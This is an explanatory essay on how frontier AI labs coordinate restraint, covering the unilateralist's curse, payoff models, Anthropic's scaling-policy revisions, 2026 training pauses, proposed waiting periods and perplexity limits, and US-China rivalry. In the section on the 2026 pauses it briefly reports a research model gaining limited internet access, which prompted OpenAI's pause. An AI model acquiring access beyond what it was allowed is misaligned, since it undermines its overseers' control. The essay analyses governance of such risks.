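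Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent. If the five labs released a model only when three of them favoured it, the chance of a harmful release would be 3%. Each lab could also raise its own standard without talking to the others. If each released only when its own estimate was above 0.83, the combined chance of a harmful release would return to 16%.

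Near-simultaneous progress makes the unilateralist's curse worse because more labs can act. A lab with a two-year lead on a capability can decide alone whether to release it during that time. If five labs reach the capability within six months, the least worried one soon decides for everybody. OpenAI did this in part when it released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview.

The 58% figure assumes that the labs' errors are unrelated. If they all rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% regardless of the number of labs, but a vote would no longer reduce it. Sharing evidence about danger therefore helps most when the evidence is good and different people check it.

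### How restraint can slow rivals down

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but that companies can sometimes solve this problem by cooperating. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other and if each one gains a lot when everyone is careful, loses little by being careful alone, gains little by rushing while others are careful, and suffers when everyone rushes.

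Suppose two labs each get 10 if both are careful and 5 if both rush. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. A lab that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 2 + 8*p* from being careful and 5 + 3*p* from rushing, so being careful is the better choice if *p* is above 60%. If a lab that was careful alone got 4 instead of 2, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

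But if rushing alone were worth 12, a lab would always do better by rushing, however much the labs trusted each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 5 for rushing would solve it, which is one reason to involve governments. Much of the dispute about unilateral restraint is over which of these games the labs are playing.

One lab's restraint can make its rivals more cautious. It can ease the pressure on a follower, which can then spend six more weeks on testing without falling further behind. It can also be evidence of danger. Suppose rivals think there is a 20% chance that a new type of model is dangerous, and that a lab would pause 80% of the time if it found a danger and 10% of the time otherwise. If the lab pauses, they should raise their estimate to 67%. They should raise it much less if the lab often pauses for other reasons, such as publicity.

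Restraint can also set a norm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. He calls the general strategy a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a leading company, whose success also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

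### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best available test of whether one company's promises influence other companies. The first version, from September 2023, set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of capability and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them.

Rivals copied parts of Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies built similar filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. By March 2026, 11 other companies had such frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Another cause was a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind.

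Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing one of its danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly didn't happen because the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished.

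Anthropic's promise to pause always depended partly on rivals. The first version of its policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise, mainly because a lab that pauses alone may only fall behind, which Anthropic calls a collective action problem.

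Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the remaining commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
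| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

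Under the policy, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before comes close to meeting this second condition. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities and lets Anthropic decide whether a model qualifies.

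Anthropic's commitment for when it leads is much like the result of the race model, because it promises to be more careful only while it is ahead. With OpenAI roughly level in September 2026, that commitment would rarely have applied. The commitment to match careful competitors is also hard to trigger, because one secretive or careless lab is enough to prevent it. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know whether either situation exists. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

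Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. It had described its responsible scaling policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people understood this as binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't follow. The post concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself.

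The stronger defence is that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. The new policy instead requires regular reports on risk, even if Anthropic decides to go ahead. But a report is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, so it is a weaker signal to rivals.

Anthropic never had to act on its old promise to pause, so we don't know whether other labs would have paused too. Rivals did copy its documents and filters, which they could do without giving up much.

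### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

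Anthropic followed with its own measures in November. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

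Given the order of events, one company's restraint could have encouraged the other's. But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) had already called for slower progress because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. Both companies also faced pressure from their own employees. As with new capabilities, the two labs could have slowed down at about the same time because they saw the same evidence.

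These pauses were too short to show how rivals respond. Eleven days of normal progress adds less than half a point to Epoch AI's index, far below the margin of error. Amodei also said that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay, so rivals could learn less about danger from it than from OpenAI's September pause.

The delay may not have harmed Anthropic much. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), and its research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Rivals can more easily copy a pause that does little harm to the lab, but copying this one may have little benefit.

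### A waiting period for new models

In their July petition for an international way to pace AI, the employees assume that if only one lab stopped, others would soon take its place. That is likely if labs make discoveries independently or follow the same evidence. An agreement would have to cover every country with a frontier lab, and inspectors would need to know how much automated AI research each lab was doing.

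Under Amodei's November proposal for American legislation, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.

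He also proposed that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
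|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their similar results don't confirm each other. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model. But research continues during each wait because the lab can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

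Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations would be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait stopped all progress, six of them would add only 84 days, while Amodei had hoped in September that pacing could provide an extra year or two.

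These estimates apply to labs that wait. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, the frontier can advance at OpenAI's speed. The proposal therefore assumes that each lab's progress depends heavily on its own best model, and that rivals will keep advancing unless the law covers them too.

Information passing between labs could also undermine the waiting period. If a company released a model during that time, a rival could use it in its own research unless the rule covered that too. To enforce the rule, evaluators would need to know when each model finished training and see records of everything staff used it for. The law would also have to define how much stronger a new model must be to require a wait, or a lab could make many small improvements and never have to wait. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement.

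### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that competition has benefits but people must keep control. Labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

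Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, *L*:

perplexity = *e*^*L*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so labs would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

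This proposal relies most directly on labs following the same scaling curve, because one number can then mark the same stage for each of them. It works less well if labs advance by finding new methods. A limit on perplexity in 2024 wouldn't necessarily have stopped OpenAI from building o1, because reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning after pre-training.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised this problem in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit could push labs to do more reinforcement learning, and they could manipulate the measure.

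Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35 to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a limit would slow progress from 14 points a year to about seven at best. Ivanov isn't sure the result would hold for closed models, especially if labs put all their effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

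Inspectors would also have to make the scores comparable. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 2.3 and its tokens average five. The second has the higher perplexity, about 10 compared with 7.4, but it predicts text better because its loss per character is 0.46 instead of 0.50. Labs would therefore need to use the same test text and measure loss per character. Inspectors would have to keep the text secret so nobody could train on it. They would also have to test unreleased models as well as public ones.

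Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Publishing scores could also intensify competition. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged the scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In the race model, such information raises the risk, but an agreement can't work unless somebody checks that labs comply. An independent auditor could check the scores privately and publish only whether each lab was within the limit.

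### Rivals outside the agreement

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the United States can achieve without China. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to limit chip exports, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

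Even the 60-day wait could use up most of the current American lead. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days is about four months, and the best Chinese model was four to five months behind in the summer of 2026. If Chinese labs advance independently, an American rule of this kind would leave the two countries almost level. If they depend on American products and methods, they would slow down too, and the United States could keep more of its lead.
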